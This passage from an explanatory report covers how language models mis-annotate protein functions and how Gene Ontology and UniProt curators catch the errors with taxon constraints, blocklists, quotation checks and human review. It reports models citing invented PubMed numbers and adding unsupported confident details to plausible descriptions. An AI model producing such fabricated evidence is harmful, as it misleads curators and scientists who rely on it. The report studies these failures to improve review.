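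A reviewer can spot a vague description or a wrong species in a single record, but a reviewer who sees one record at a time would be unlikely to notice that a model has used the same label 12 times, as in the *E. coli* case. An impossible function, like mycothiol synthesis in *E. coli*, can also be spotted in a single record, but only by someone who knows the organism. Database curators can turn some of that knowledge into written rules.

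### Errors that look right

The most common error in the study was a confident description of the wrong protein. In one example, the model described a phosphatase, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups, as a calcium sensor. The text was fluent and consistent, with no sign of a problem. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know the protein already or search separately for related sequences and known domains. The model cannot flag such errors because it has no reliable signal that separates its best descriptions from its worst.

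A description can also be mostly right but include a detail that the evidence doesn't support. The model correctly described one protein as part of Complex I, which helps cells produce energy, but added that it was essential for assembling the complex, which the curated entry did not support. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko consider such additions especially dangerous. They suggest that the model learned from its training examples that good annotations contain specific details, so it added them whether or not the sequence justified them. Reviewers have to check each claim separately to catch this, because a correct main function can make the rest seem trustworthy.

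Invented sources are a related problem. UniProt descriptions often end with an evidence code and the PubMed number of a paper, and the model learned to copy this format. About 31% of its descriptions cited at least one paper. Of these, 97% included a PubMed number that was not in the curated entry, and only 3.5% shared any number with it. Good descriptions had this problem too. Of the citing descriptions that scored 10, 80% included at least one PubMed number that was not in the curated entry.

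The model could not have worked out these numbers, because a protein's sequence contains no information about which paper described it. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko say a program can easily detect a fake citation by looking it up in PubMed. This may be too optimistic if the program only checks that the number exists, since an invented number will often belong to a real paper on another subject. The program or a reviewer also has to check that the paper is about the right protein.

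### Reading too much into the evidence

A model can draw the wrong conclusion even when it works from a published paper. *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, a small study by Liu, Nishida and colleagues from March 2026, examined 20 passages that a language model had labelled with GO terms for biological processes. The model proposed 104 terms that were missing from the reference annotations.

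Eighteen of these were correct. The passages supported them, but the reference annotations had left them out. One was "photoreceptor cell outer segment organization", a term the Gene Ontology added in 2011, a year after annotators labelled the passages. A benchmark that treated the reference as complete would have counted it as an error.

The study sorted the remaining 86 errors into five types:

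| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | The model takes one observation as evidence of a much larger process | "Animal organ development", from a passage about part of a light-sensing cell | 31 |
| Inferential overreach | The model adds a cause or mechanism that the passage doesn't mention | "Apoptotic process", from the word "degeneration" | 28 |
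| Keyword association | A familiar word triggers a related term | "Male gonad development", from the word "testis" | 11 |
| Wrong level of detail | The term is on the right branch of the vocabulary but is too broad or too narrow | "Photoreceptor cell development", where the passage concerned the outer segment | 11 |
| Wrong kind of process | The term comes from an unrelated branch | A memory process instead of a learning process | 5 |

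The first two types make up 69% of the errors. (The paper gives 57% because it counts all 104 terms, including the 18 correct ones.) Errors of both types look plausible because the passage contains something relevant. Apoptosis is a particular form of programmed cell death, and cells can degenerate in other ways. A reviewer who remembers only that apoptosis involves dying cells might accept the term, even though the passage gives no evidence of that mechanism.

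Keyword errors are easier to see if the reviewer has the passage open. Without it, a term like "male gonad development" looks reasonable for a gene active in the testis. To spot errors in the level of detail, the reviewer needs to know the neighbouring GO terms as well as the passage.

Human annotators had made similar mistakes in the reference data. They labeled one passage about mouse skin "visual perception", apparently because it mentioned a "visual boundary". Liu and colleagues looked at only 20 passages and published without peer review, so the exact proportions could easily change in a larger study.

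AI agents, which can run several steps of an analysis on their own, similarly over-interpret sequence evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Large Language Models for Complex Protein-Set Functional Annotation* (2026) tests three agent setups, two using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each agent received 73 groups of related proteins and the results of standard searches for similar sequences, known domains and signs of secretion. It had to judge how relevant each group was to calcification, the process in which organisms form hard mineral structures such as shells.

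The agents covered every group but made three common errors. They rated some proteins highly only because those proteins contained a short repeated motif, which is weak evidence because proteins with different functions can share a motif. They also treated ordinary metabolic enzymes with weak signs of secretion as matrix proteins, which organisms release to build the framework for the mineral. Finally, they trusted the names of database entries that matched repetitive sequences, even though such sequences can resemble each other by chance.

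In each case, the agent cited real search results, so a reviewer who checked only that the evidence existed would have found nothing wrong. To reject the rating, the reviewer had to know how much a motif or match can prove and what the enzyme normally does in a cell.

The researchers ran each setup three times with the same instructions and data. Two runs of the same setup gave the same rating to between 34% and 74% of the groups. Some of the changes were small, especially between the two lowest ratings. But individual runs placed between 0 and 12 groups in the highest category, and the researchers kept only three there in their final table. The run with 12 therefore rated at least nine groups too high, and the run with none missed all three. Repeating a run can reveal unstable judgements, but not mistakes that an agent makes every time.

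### Repeating findings that biologists have abandoned

An annotation can match its source and still be wrong if later research has overturned the source. One example is the human protein STK19, whose name stands for "serine/threonine kinase 19". Researchers reported that it activated NRAS, a protein involved in many melanomas. A 2019 review, *An RNA Metabolism and Surveillance Quartet in the Major Histocompatibility Complex*, described it as a nuclear kinase whose malfunction can cause melanoma.

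There were already signs that STK19 had a different role. In 2016, *Multiomic Analysis of the UV-Induced DNA Damage Response* reported that cells with less STK19 were more sensitive to ultraviolet light and had trouble restarting gene activity afterwards. Rodríguez-Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence That STK19 Is Not an NRAS-dependent Melanoma Driver*, found no evidence that STK19 was an NRAS-directed kinase. They also found that databases had the wrong starting point for the protein. Cells make a shorter version, and the supposed cancer mutation lies outside the part of the gene that encodes it.

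Defenders of the original claim published a reply, and the record reflected the disagreement for a time. UniProt previously described STK19 as a probably inactive kinase that may control NRAS through another kinase, and Proteopedia still displays that description. By 2024 the evidence for a different function was much stronger. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutations found in cancer patients compromise DNA binding*, determined the protein's structure and found three domains of a type that often binds DNA. *STK19 positions TFIIH for cell-free transcription-coupled DNA repair* reported that frog egg extracts without STK19 could not properly repair DNA damage that blocks the copying of genes into RNA.

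In December 2024 the committee that names human genes changed STK19 to WHR1, for "winged helix repair factor 1". The gene's page on Xenbase, a database for *Xenopus* frogs, records the new name, but its summary from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information still describes the gene as encoding a kinase. The newer UniProt text on the Human Protein Atlas describes a DNA repair protein. A language model that reads these sources will find both the old and the new function.

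Wood and colleagues say that outdated findings persist in language models because the older literature often outweighs the corrections. They don't measure how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible. Many papers and database records from before the correction used the name "serine/threonine kinase 19", which links the protein to the wrong function. Their other examples include TCF25 and the yeast TTT complex. Biologists first described TCF25 as a transcription factor and now link it to quality control in ribosomes. For nearly a generation, biologists thought the TTT complex was involved in remodelling chromatin, the packaging of DNA, but it helps certain other proteins mature.

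Superseded findings are especially hard to catch because they can pass all the usual checks. If a model extracts "STK19 is a kinase" from an old paper, the reviewer will find that the paper exists, that it concerns the right protein, and that the passage supports the label. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know about the later work or search for it, including under the protein's new name.

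Databases can help by recording disputes alongside the findings they concern. The STK19 record in Affinage, an online collection of gene records, still lists the kinase result but marks it as low-confidence and cites the 2020 paper that challenged it.

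## Which mistakes can written rules catch?

Written rules work best on impossible labels, such as milk production in a bacterium. A curator who sees one can write down why it is wrong, and a program can then test every other label for the same fault. The GO Consortium's *Best Practices* collects rules of this kind for outside groups that predict GO annotations. The Consortium does not currently include AI function predictions in its own database because they are not yet precise enough, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

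### Functions a species can't have

Some GO terms make sense only for certain taxa, which are named groups of organisms such as mammals. Curators record these limits as taxon constraints. *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development* (Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall, 2010) described two kinds. *Only_in_taxon*, which the Consortium's guidelines shorten to *in_taxon*, restricts a term to one group, so only mammalian proteins can have the label "lactation". *Never_in_taxon* excludes one group. For example, "secretory granule" can't be used for the Ascomycota, the fungi that include baker's yeast.

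A term's subtypes and parts inherit its constraints. "Lactation" gets its limit from "mammary gland development", so curators don't have to restrict each term separately. Constraints also pass down the tree of species, so a limit to mammals automatically covers a bat species that nobody has annotated before. They don't pass along "regulates" links, because one organism can regulate a process in another.

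In one case, a program found weak matches between some fruit fly proteins and short domains in InterPro, a database of protein families and domains. Another program looked up the GO terms linked to those domains and labeled the proteins "photosynthesis, light reaction". This term falls under "photosynthesis", which curators had restricted to green plants, bacteria, archaea and a group of single-celled organisms called Euglenozoa. The Consortium's weekly check therefore flagged the two annotations, along with eight that gave flies a "bacterial-type flagellum". Curators removed all ten, and FlyBase, the fruit fly database, stopped the error from coming back by requiring stronger domain matches.

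That check caught the labels only after they had reached the central GO collection. Huntley, Sawford and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, describe how UniProt and its partners use the same constraints earlier:

| Point in the pipeline | Impossible label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| InterPro links a protein family to a GO term | A mitochondrial enzyme complex, in bacteria | Curators choose a broader term without "mitochondrial" |
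| A curator enters an annotation | Any term outside its permitted group | The entry software blocks it |
| UniProt processes automatic annotations | A peroxisome in *Entamoeba*, an amoeba that has none | A program deletes the label |
| UniProt processes automatic annotations | "Cytoplasm", for a viral protein | A program changes it to "host cell cytoplasm" |
| The Consortium checks its whole collection | Photosynthesis in a fruit fly | A program reports it to the database that supplied it |

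UniProt prefers to correct the link between a protein family and a term, because this fixes the annotation for every protein in the family at once. When the link is right for nearly all of them, removing it would delete many valid annotations, so UniProt keeps the link and removes the few wrong annotations afterwards.

Curators still have to deal with exceptions. One check flagged a correct photosynthesis label on a viral protein. Some viruses that infect photosynthetic bacteria carry a gene for part of the photosynthetic machinery. The Consortium kept the rule, and the databases ignore that flag. Deegan and colleagues deliberately made their first constraints too strict and loosened any that flagged correct annotations. For example, they originally allowed "photosynthesis" only for green plants and bacteria.

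The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to write the constraints. In January 2010 there were 445 for more than 28,000 terms, although each one also applied to the terms that inherited it. A constraint could have stopped the prediction that *E. coli* makes mycothiol, but only if a curator had already restricted that function. Curators of other vocabularies can share the work. As *The Gene Ontology resource* explains, the Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, limits "leukocyte" to vertebrates, and GO terms such as "monocyte differentiation" inherit the limit.

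*Eliciting the Functional Taxonomy from protein annotations and taxa* argues that writing constraints by hand for almost 40,000 terms is impractical, and presents a program that derives them from how often each term occurs in each group of organisms. But a term may be missing from a group only because nobody has studied it there. When Deegan and colleagues used a similar search to suggest constraints, they found that "stipule development" (stipules are small outgrowths at the base of a leaf) had annotations only from thale cress. Other plants have stipules too, so the team checked each suggested constraint by hand.

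### Terms that programs should avoid

GO terms also go out of date. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, the Consortium retired 4,173 of them, about a tenth of those that existed at the start. A model trained on older annotations can therefore predict terms that no longer exist. Some have an official replacement that a program can substitute, but for others a curator has to decide what the annotation should become.

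Curators have marked some current terms "do not annotate". "S phase" is one, because it names a period in the cell cycle and a protein's function can't be a period of time. A second list covers terms such as "response to stress", which only programs may use. Huntley and colleagues explain that a paper should always state which kind of stress the researchers applied, so a curator can choose a more specific term, but a program that labels a whole family may have no narrower term that is true of every member.

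A NOT annotation records that a protein lacks a function, for example because an experiment didn't detect it or because the protein has lost the amino acids that the reaction needs. It also rules out the narrower terms below it, whereas an ordinary annotation implies all the broader terms above it. If curators gave STK19 a NOT annotation for "protein kinase activity", a model could no longer label it with "protein serine/threonine kinase activity". The model could still propose a broader term, because a protein that isn't a protein kinase may be some other enzyme.

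A subtler mistake is to predict that a protein regulates a process it is part of, which the rule on "regulation of" terms forbids. The two roles are easy to confuse in experiments, because breaking a part of a process usually changes how the process runs. A protein that helps copy DNA belongs under "DNA replication", not "regulation of DNA replication". It may still regulate one particular activity within replication, but that is a separate annotation.

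Blocklists cover problem terms that no general rule describes. The GO Consortium advises developers to keep a list of such terms. It suggests including "extracellular exosome", because many existing annotations to it are questionable, and "apoptotic process", because it needs particular care when taxon constraints are not in place. UniProt's blocklist names specific combinations of protein and term. According to Huntley and colleagues, these combinations come from curators' reviews of automatic annotations, warnings that curators have written in UniProt entries, and NOT annotations. The list blocks a combination whether a program or a curator proposes it.

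### Labels that can't both be true

Some labels are possible on their own but not together. Mitochondria have their own ribosomes, built from different proteins than the ribosomes in the rest of the cell. If a model assigns the same protein to both kinds of ribosome, at least one label is wrong. The Consortium gives this as an example of a sanity check and warns that developers will need many more.

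Wood, Carbon and colleagues (2020), in *Term Matrix*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They built a tool that takes a list of GO terms and counts the genes annotated to both terms in each pair. Processes that work closely together, such as transcription and chromatin organisation, share many genes. When a pair shared only a few, curators read the evidence behind each annotation and corrected the mistakes. If no shared genes remained, they turned the pair into a rule. Under one such rule, a gene should not be involved in both transfer RNA metabolism and protein folding.

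The rules allow exceptions. Curators can exempt a particular gene or gene family from a rule, or list a third term that makes a pair acceptable. "Cytoplasmic translation" and "protein targeting" normally conflict, but the worm gene *prx-10* may have both because it is a fusion of two genes. Without the exception, the program would flag a correct annotation every time it ran.

A conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which label to remove. A curator has to work that out, often from the original paper. For example, cells with less SLBP, a protein that processes RNA, grow slowly and pile up in the phase when they copy their DNA. This delay is an indirect effect, but annotators had concluded from it that SLBP takes part in DNA replication. A taxon constraint would not have caught the error, because the label rested on a real observation and named a process that human cells do have.

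The conflict could also come from the vocabulary itself. "Protein citrullination", a chemical change to a protein, was once classified under "citrulline biosynthetic process", the production of free citrulline. Every correct annotation to the first term therefore implied a false one to the second. Wood, Carbon and colleagues removed the link between the terms without changing the annotations.

### Names

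Models that name proteins have to follow another set of rules. NCBI's *International Protein Nomenclature Guidelines*, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information wrote with European and Swiss institutes and an American protein database, are mostly about form, and a program can check many of them by searching for forbidden words and patterns:

| Name that breaks a rule | Accepted name | Reason |
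|---|---|---|
| Ribonuclease protein | Ribonuclease | "-ase" already marks an enzyme |
| Caveolin-II | Caveolin-2 | Names use Arabic numerals |
| Possible acetylornithine deacetylase | Putative acetylornithine deacetylase | "Putative" is the accepted word for doubt |
| Uncharacterized protein conserved in archaea | Uncharacterized protein | The default name takes no additions |
| Ten-eleven translocation-1 | Methylcytosine dioxygenase TET1 | A name should not refer to a position on a chromosome |

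Other rules help prevent false names from spreading. A name should not normally include an organism, a disease, a tissue or a location in the cell, because programs copy names between species and these details may be wrong for the new species. "Minichromosome maintenance complex component 7" is misleading in an organism without minichromosomes, so the guidelines recommend "DNA replication licensing factor MCM7". They also discourage names that contain a locus tag, an identifier for one position in one genome, because the tag would be wrong for a protein from any other genome.

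The rules about uncertainty need more judgement. "Flavodoxin family protein" means that the protein may be a flavodoxin or only a relative of one. "Putative" is for cases where the named activity is the most likely one but some doubt remains, and NCBI warns against adding it automatically to every weak match. A program can check whether "putative" is in the right place, but someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies it. Checking the format also won't catch a well-formed name on the wrong protein, such as "enolase" on a protein that isn't an enolase.

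### Identifiers and quotations

Language models can invent PubMed numbers and whole references, with realistic authors, journals and dates (*CheckIfExist*, 2026). A program can reject any PubMed number, GO identifier or EC number that doesn't exist. The GO Consortium already checks that each of its links to enzyme databases leads to a valid identifier.

A database can catch an invented identifier that happens to belong to a real paper by requiring other details from the paper. In the *complete workflow* from LinkML, a project that develops standard data formats, each claim about a gene must have a reference identifier and a direct quotation that supports it. The paper's title is optional, but the software also checks it if the annotator gives one. An invented identifier would then pass only if the quotation, and the title if given, matched the paper it belongs to.

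To check a quotation, the software fetches the publication from PubMed or PMC, a free archive of full papers. According to LinkML's *How It Works*, the software converts the quotation and the paper to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and drops notes in square brackets. It then searches the paper for the exact string of words that remains. No AI judges whether two sentences mean roughly the same thing, so a paraphrase fails and repeating the check gives the same result. Removing bracketed text can also delete chemical notation, so LinkML has added a setting to preserve it.

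An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the paper, but they may not support the annotation. They could describe another protein, or a hypothesis that the experiments disproved. Quoting only part of a sentence can reverse its meaning. If a paper says "we found no evidence that this protein is a kinase", the words "this protein is a kinase" will pass the check. A curator who reads the whole sentence would notice the error at once, and the software saves time by taking the curator straight to that sentence.

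### What the rules have removed

Published counts show that the rules remove many errors, but the largest count is doubtful. Huntley and colleagues say that the first use of taxon constraints led to the correction of about 1.6 million wrong annotations, citing Deegan and colleagues. But that paper's tables list only 5,874 violations among roughly 1.66 million annotations. The larger figure may come from UniProt's huge set of automatic annotations, which the 2010 tables don't include. Someone may also have confused it with the number of annotations checked, since the two are close.

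The smaller count is more informative because it separates errors made by people from those made by programs. About 89% of the violations had evidence codes that people assign by hand, and automatic programs accounted for the remaining 639. Many of the manual violations came from a single misunderstanding, in which annotators gave viral proteins the term for a part of the cell, such as "endosome lumen", instead of the matching "host" term.

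Wood, Carbon and colleagues reported 107 rules on conflicting pairs, and corrections to 289 manual and more than 52,700 automatic annotations. Curators made many of these corrections while working out the rules, so they can't all be attributed to the software. The automatic total is much larger because one correction can remove thousands of copies of an error. In a study of cohesin, a protein complex that holds chromosomes together, deleting a single link between an InterPro family and a GO term removed over 7,000 annotations.

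BerkeleyBOP's *gorule report*, an undated snapshot of the Consortium's automatic tests, has about 5,900 taxon flags across 40 source files. Two-thirds are in one file of annotations from the Gene Ontology's family trees. Only four flags concern retracted papers. A flag is a reason to look at an annotation and does not always lead to its removal. Before each release, a quality assurance manager also reviews annotation statistics for problems the automatic checks may have missed.

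None of these counts gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many wrong annotations passed the same tests. They also come mainly from human curators and older programs, so they are little evidence of how well the rules would work on annotations from a model like DeepECtransformer.

That model's prediction for YciO would probably have passed them all. *E. coli* does carry out the predicted reaction, so no taxon constraint applies. The protein belongs to the right broad family, and the enzyme's name is well formed. The prediction would also pass a quotation check, because Kim and colleagues did report the activity in their paper. It took an expert on the protein to reject it. Now that de Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues have published the evidence, UniProt's curators could add this combination of protein and function to the blocklist, and software would reject the same prediction from another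 model.

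## How does a curator review an AI-generated annotation?

How well a curator can review an AI-generated annotation depends a lot on what they read. Some review systems save time by showing a short extract from the paper along with the model's reasoning. In others, the curator is expected to read the whole paper.

### The Gene Ontology's rule

A trained curator must review any annotation that an AI system extracts from a paper before GO accepts it. According to Wood and colleagues, the curator must verify the experimental evidence and check that the annotation is accurate and meets GO's standards. Once it passes, it counts as an ordinary experimental annotation, which programs may copy to other proteins.

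Other major databases seem to work the same way. In January 2026, Wood and colleagues knew of no database on either of two international lists of core resources that had added AI-extracted data without human oversight.

GO is stricter about functions that a model predicts from a protein's sequence. It excludes them because it aims to be "a reliable source of reviewed and curated knowledge" (*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

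The reviewer's experience also matters. GO took part in a test in which language models wrote definitions for new vocabulary terms. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The test did not cover annotations, but a wrong annotation can be just as plausible.

### One paper's route through GOFlowLLM

*GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares annotations for this kind of review. The system works on papers about microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes. A microRNA binds to a gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy that the cell uses to make protein. The cell may then break down the mRNA, or keep it but make less protein from it. GO has a term for each mechanism and a more general term for papers that don't establish the mechanism.

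GO curators already had a flowchart for choosing between the three terms. Green and colleagues turned each step into a yes/no question for a language model and added guidance where the wording was ambiguous. For example, one step reads "Functional interaction by reporter assay?" They expanded it into a question about whether the paper used such an assay to show that the microRNA acts on an mRNA, and listed the experiments that count. In the most common one, researchers attach part of the target mRNA to the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, so the cells glow less if the microRNA acts on that part.

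Suppose a paper reports that a microRNA silences a gene in heart cells. The system first checks that the paper describes a binding experiment and doesn't concern a cluster of microRNAs, which would need more complicated treatment. It then works through the flowchart. For each question, it loads the section of the paper most likely to contain the answer, such as the methods or the results. The model writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no. Each answer determines the next question, until the last one leads to a GO term.

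The model also selects a passage to support its decisions. At this step the software only lets it produce text that appears in the paper, so it can't invent a quotation. LinkML's software instead looks for false quotations after the model has written them. Restricting what a model can write requires direct access to its word choices, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their leading models. Green and colleagues therefore used QwQ-32B, a smaller model they could run themselves. It wasn't the best model of its kind at the time, so a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

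The annotation also has to name the target, which is the gene that the microRNA silences. The model chooses the target from the Europe PMC index's list of genes mentioned in the paper.

A curator then opens the result in Argilla, a tool for reviewing machine-learning data. The screen shows each question with the model's reasoning, evidence and decision, followed by the final annotation. The curator answers four questions:

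- Does the model's reasoning address the questions well?
- Does the evidence support the decisions?
- Is the final annotation correct?
- Did the model identify all the targets correctly?

The curator can also add comments and list any targets that the model missed or wrongly included. RNAcentral, a database of RNAs that don't code for proteins, displays the unreviewed results and labels them as extracted by a language model. These results can't enter GO until a curator has checked them.

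The GO Consortium asks outside groups to make their predictions explainable. A curator who sees only a microRNA and a GO term has to start again from the paper to check them, but a screen like this also shows the model's reasoning, so the curator can find the step where the model went wrong.

### What the reviewers found

Green and colleagues ran the system on 6,996 open-access papers that GO curators had not yet annotated. In 58 hours it proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 papers. (Wood and colleagues give the number as 1,826, probably from an earlier version of the study.) By comparison, GO's curators had covered about 1,400 microRNA papers in a decade.

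Three experienced GO curators and an RNA expert then reviewed a random sample of 60 of the 1,785 papers.

| Reviewers' judgement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The GO term was correct | 52 | 86.7% |
| The reasoning was sound | 55 | 91.7% |
| The evidence was adequate | 56 | 93.3% |
| The targets were correct | 57 | 95% |

It helps to ask about the term, reasoning and evidence separately, because a curator who approved every annotation with good-looking evidence would let some wrong terms through. The term was wrong in eight papers, but the evidence was inadequate in only four, so at least four of the wrong annotations came with evidence that the reviewers considered adequate. By the same arithmetic, at least three came with reasoning that they considered sound.

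Most of the errors occurred because the model misattributed the results of qRT-PCR, which measures how much of a particular RNA is present. Curators use this measurement to tell the two mechanisms apart, because the amount of mRNA falls if the cell is breaking it down. When the model misread the result, it usually chose a mechanism that the paper hadn't established. The general term would often still have been right, so a reviewer could correct the annotation instead of rejecting it.

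Errors were also most common with the term for reduced protein production, which was correct for only five of ten papers. The term for mRNA breakdown was correct for 39 of 42 papers, and the general term was correct for all eight. Curators with limited time might therefore check annotations with the reduced-production term first, although ten papers are too few to estimate its error rate well. The true share of correct annotations for that term could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

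Even the overall result is fairly uncertain. With 52 of 60 papers correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 93%. Across all 1,785 papers, that would mean roughly 120 to 430 have the wrong term. The sample is large enough to show that the system is useful and that its output needs review, but not whether the system is more accurate than a similar one that scores 80% or 90%.

The results for targets are harder to interpret. In an earlier check of 20 papers that curators had already annotated, the model got all the targets right in only 15. In four of the other five, it included genes that were mentioned in the paper but not tested with a luciferase experiment. In the fifth, the right gene was missing from Europe PMC's list, so the model couldn't choose it. Green and colleagues call target identification the most critical part of this work, and they use the lower figure of about 75%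 in their discussion. It isn't clear why the model did so much better on the later sample.

A fully correct annotation needs both the right term and the right targets. Between 49 and 52 of the 60 papers (82 to 87%) met both conditions, depending on how the errors overlapped.

The sample also can't show how many annotations the system missed, because it came only from papers that the model had annotated. The system had set aside the other 5,211 papers as unsuitable. If the system wrongly set aside a good paper, no reviewer in this study would have seen it.

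All these figures measure the model's accuracy. They don't measure how often the reviewers caught errors, because the reviewers' own judgement was the standard for correctness. If a reviewer accepted a wrong annotation, the study counted it as correct.

### Why this was an easy case

The task suited a language model unusually well. The experiments are fairly standard, and curators had already written down how to interpret them. The system chose between three terms, while GO has about 26,000 for biological processes. Green and colleagues removed many difficult papers by accepting only those that named a single microRNA with a recognised identifier. They expect the approach to perform poorly on new biology, for which no flowchart exists.

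In this setting, the time curators spent on each paper fell from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 10, a saving of 67 to 83%. Wood and colleagues put it at around 80%. At those speeds, curators would need 150 to 300 hours to review all 1,785 papers, compared with almost 900 hours to annotate them from scratch. Wood and colleagues call this task "relatively straightforward", and the saving would probably be smaller if the reviewer had to weigh several unfamiliar experiments.

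The choice of comparison also affects how accurate such a system appears. Green and colleagues ran GOFlowLLM on 110 papers that curators had annotated before 2022, and it gave the same term as the curators in only 25. However, GO had changed its guidelines in late 2021 and introduced a more specific term. The reviewers rechecked ten of the papers and found that the model agreed with the old annotation in three but was correct by current standards in nine. An automatic comparison with the old records would have counted most of those nine correct answers as errors.

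### What an extract leaves out

Reviewers of GOFlowLLM's output could consult the full text, but they usually felt able to decide without it. This probably accounts for much of the time saved, but the reviewer then depends on the model to have found the right part of the paper.

The model sometimes misses evidence because it can only select from one section at a time, and authors don't always describe an experiment in the section it searches. It also can't read supplementary files. Some papers mentioned the required qRT-PCR experiment in the main text but reported it fully only in the supplement. A reviewer who sees only the extract can't tell whether the researchers skipped the experiment or described it elsewhere.

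A more serious problem is that evidence elsewhere in the paper may contradict the annotation. Suppose the extract says that cells glowed less when researchers added the microRNA. Later in the paper, the researchers alter the site where the microRNA is supposed to bind, and the cells glow just as weakly as before. The second experiment suggests that the microRNA doesn't act through that site. The extract is accurate and supports the annotation, but a curator who read the whole paper would probably reject the annotation.

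Omissions are also hard to see. A reviewer can catch a gene that the researchers never tested by asking for the experiment and finding that there isn't one. But nothing on the screen looks wrong when the model leaves out a gene that they did test, or chooses a general term although the paper contains evidence for a more specific one. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes overlooks such evidence, partly because it loads only certain sections of the paper.

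A curator who starts with the model's answer hasn't formed an independent opinion, and people tend to agree with suggestions. Well-written reasoning from the model can strengthen this tendency. The reasoning is also model output, so when it describes an experiment, someone still has to check that description against the paper.

Reviewing an extract is much better than no review, and Green and colleagues report that curators could easily spot unsupported annotations. But they didn't compare curators who saw only the extract with curators who read the full paper, so we can't say how many extra errors the slower method would catch.

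CIViC, a database about the clinical significance of mutations in cancer, lets contributors use AI to draft a summary of a paper only after they have read the paper. Under CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies* of December 2025, they must check every point in the draft against the paper and should edit the text substantially. CIViC's editors may use AI to flag possible problems, but a person must make every decision to approve or reject.

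In one of the policy's examples, a curator reads a paper about a drug for patients with a BRAF mutation, asks an AI tool for a summary, and compares the summary with the paper's results section. The curator then corrects some wrong patient numbers and one statement that was too confident. A reviewer who saw only the summary could not have known that the numbers were wrong.

CIViC's approach loses most of the time that GOFlowLLM saves, because reading the paper is the slow part. That may be reasonable for a database whose records concern patients' treatment. GO's rule, as Wood and colleagues describe it, specifies what the curator must verify but not how much of the paper to read, so it allows either approach.

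The paper's authors, who already know what else is in it, could also check the annotation. Wood and colleagues suggest this could work if the screen were simple enough and the AI system accurate enough. *Engaging the scientific community in high-quality biocuration* (Raciti, Coort and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 57% of authors respond when PomBase asks them to curate their papers. But PomBase serves a close community, and other databases find it harder to recruit volunteers. Authors may also overstate what their experiments prove, so a curator would still need to check the annotation afterwards.

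### Drafts that mark their own doubts

In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, Bouzinier and Etin (2026) tried a different design, in which the AI system marks the least certain parts of its draft. They wanted to record the findings of genetics papers in enough detail for doctors and programs to use. Their format divides each paper into items of evidence, such as one experiment or one statistical result. Each item contains one or more assertions and labels for the method, the kind of genetic target and the credibility of the finding.

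A geneticist annotated four papers by hand. The AI system then received these annotations as examples, together with the rules of the format, and drafted annotations for two more papers. One paper linked the gene *IL23R* to Crohn's disease, and the other tested a genetic risk score for heart disease.

The system could attach two kinds of note to its drafts. It marked an *uncertainty* when it was unclear which label applied, for example when the mode of inheritance was borderline. It marked an *assumption* when it made a choice with little support from the text. For example, the Crohn's disease paper cited earlier work on mice, and the system had to classify that work as a separate item of evidence or as background. The system made six notes of each kind.

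Every assertion also had to have a page number and a short phrase from the paper, usually fewer than 15 words, or the software rejected the annotation. A phrase this short isn't enough to judge the assertion by, so the reviewer has to go to the page and read the text around it. This is slower than reviewing GOFlowLLM's longer extracts, but the reviewer sees more context.

One of the study's authors then ruled on the drafts assertion by assertion. AI tools made suggestions during this review as well, but the human reviewer had the final say. The system had drafted nine items:

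| Decision | Items |
|---|---|
| Approved as drafted | 1 |
| Approved, with notes that didn't prevent approval | 3 |
| Edited | 5 |
| Rejected | 0 |

Most of the edits changed labels or credibility ratings and left the factual claims alone. The reviewer also added a few items the system had missed, including a drug trial that the Crohn's disease paper had cited. To add missing items, a reviewer has to know the whole paper, and a screen that shows only the model's proposals gives little help.

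The lack of rejections is weak evidence that the drafts were scientifically correct. The reviewer's expertise was in data curation and the format, not genetics, and they checked only whether the assertions matched the paper and the labels followed the rules. An assertion that matched a flawed paper could therefore pass. Bouzinier and Etin describe the work as a feasibility study, and nine items from two papers are too few to show much about accuracy.

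The notes could save a reviewer a lot of time if the system flags uncertainty where it makes errors, but twelve notes on nine items are too few to test this. There is reason for caution because another model, DeepECtransformer, gave its wrong prediction for YciO a higher score than its correct one for YgfF. If reviewers learn to read only the marked parts, an unmarked mistake will get less attention than it would have without any notes. GOFlowLLM avoids this problem by showing the reasoning for every decision, but this gives the reviewer more to read.

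### Keeping a record of the decision

Databases usually record which paper supports an annotation, but not which passage or how the curator reached the decision. When Green and colleagues compared GOFlowLLM with earlier annotations, they could check only the final term, because nobody had recorded the curators' answers to the flowchart questions. GOFlowLLM saves the model's reasoning, evidence and answers, so a later curator can go back to the step that went wrong.

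Rejected suggestions are also worth keeping. If a curator deletes a wrong annotation, the model may propose it again and another curator will have to repeat the review. Wood and colleagues recommend collecting rejections systematically to measure how often a model is wrong and to find its recurring mistakes. They also recommend recording what curators add, because this shows what the model missed.

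A record of one corrected suggestion might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | A microRNA silences a gene by reducing protein production (GO:0035278) |
| Source of the suggestion | The model's name and version, and the instructions it received |
| Evidence shown | A passage from the results section |
| Decision | Corrected to the general term (GO:0035195) |
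| Reason | The qRT-PCR result was for a different RNA |
| What the curator read | The extract and the results section |

The curator's reason for rejecting an annotation is probably the most useful part of the review. If a database recorded only that curators had rejected eight of 60 annotations, its developers would know the error rate but not what to change. Because Green and colleagues recorded the causes, they could see that qRT-PCR was the main problem. They propose to state more clearly, in both the model's instructions and the flowchart, what evidence each term requires. A clearer flowchart would also help human curators.

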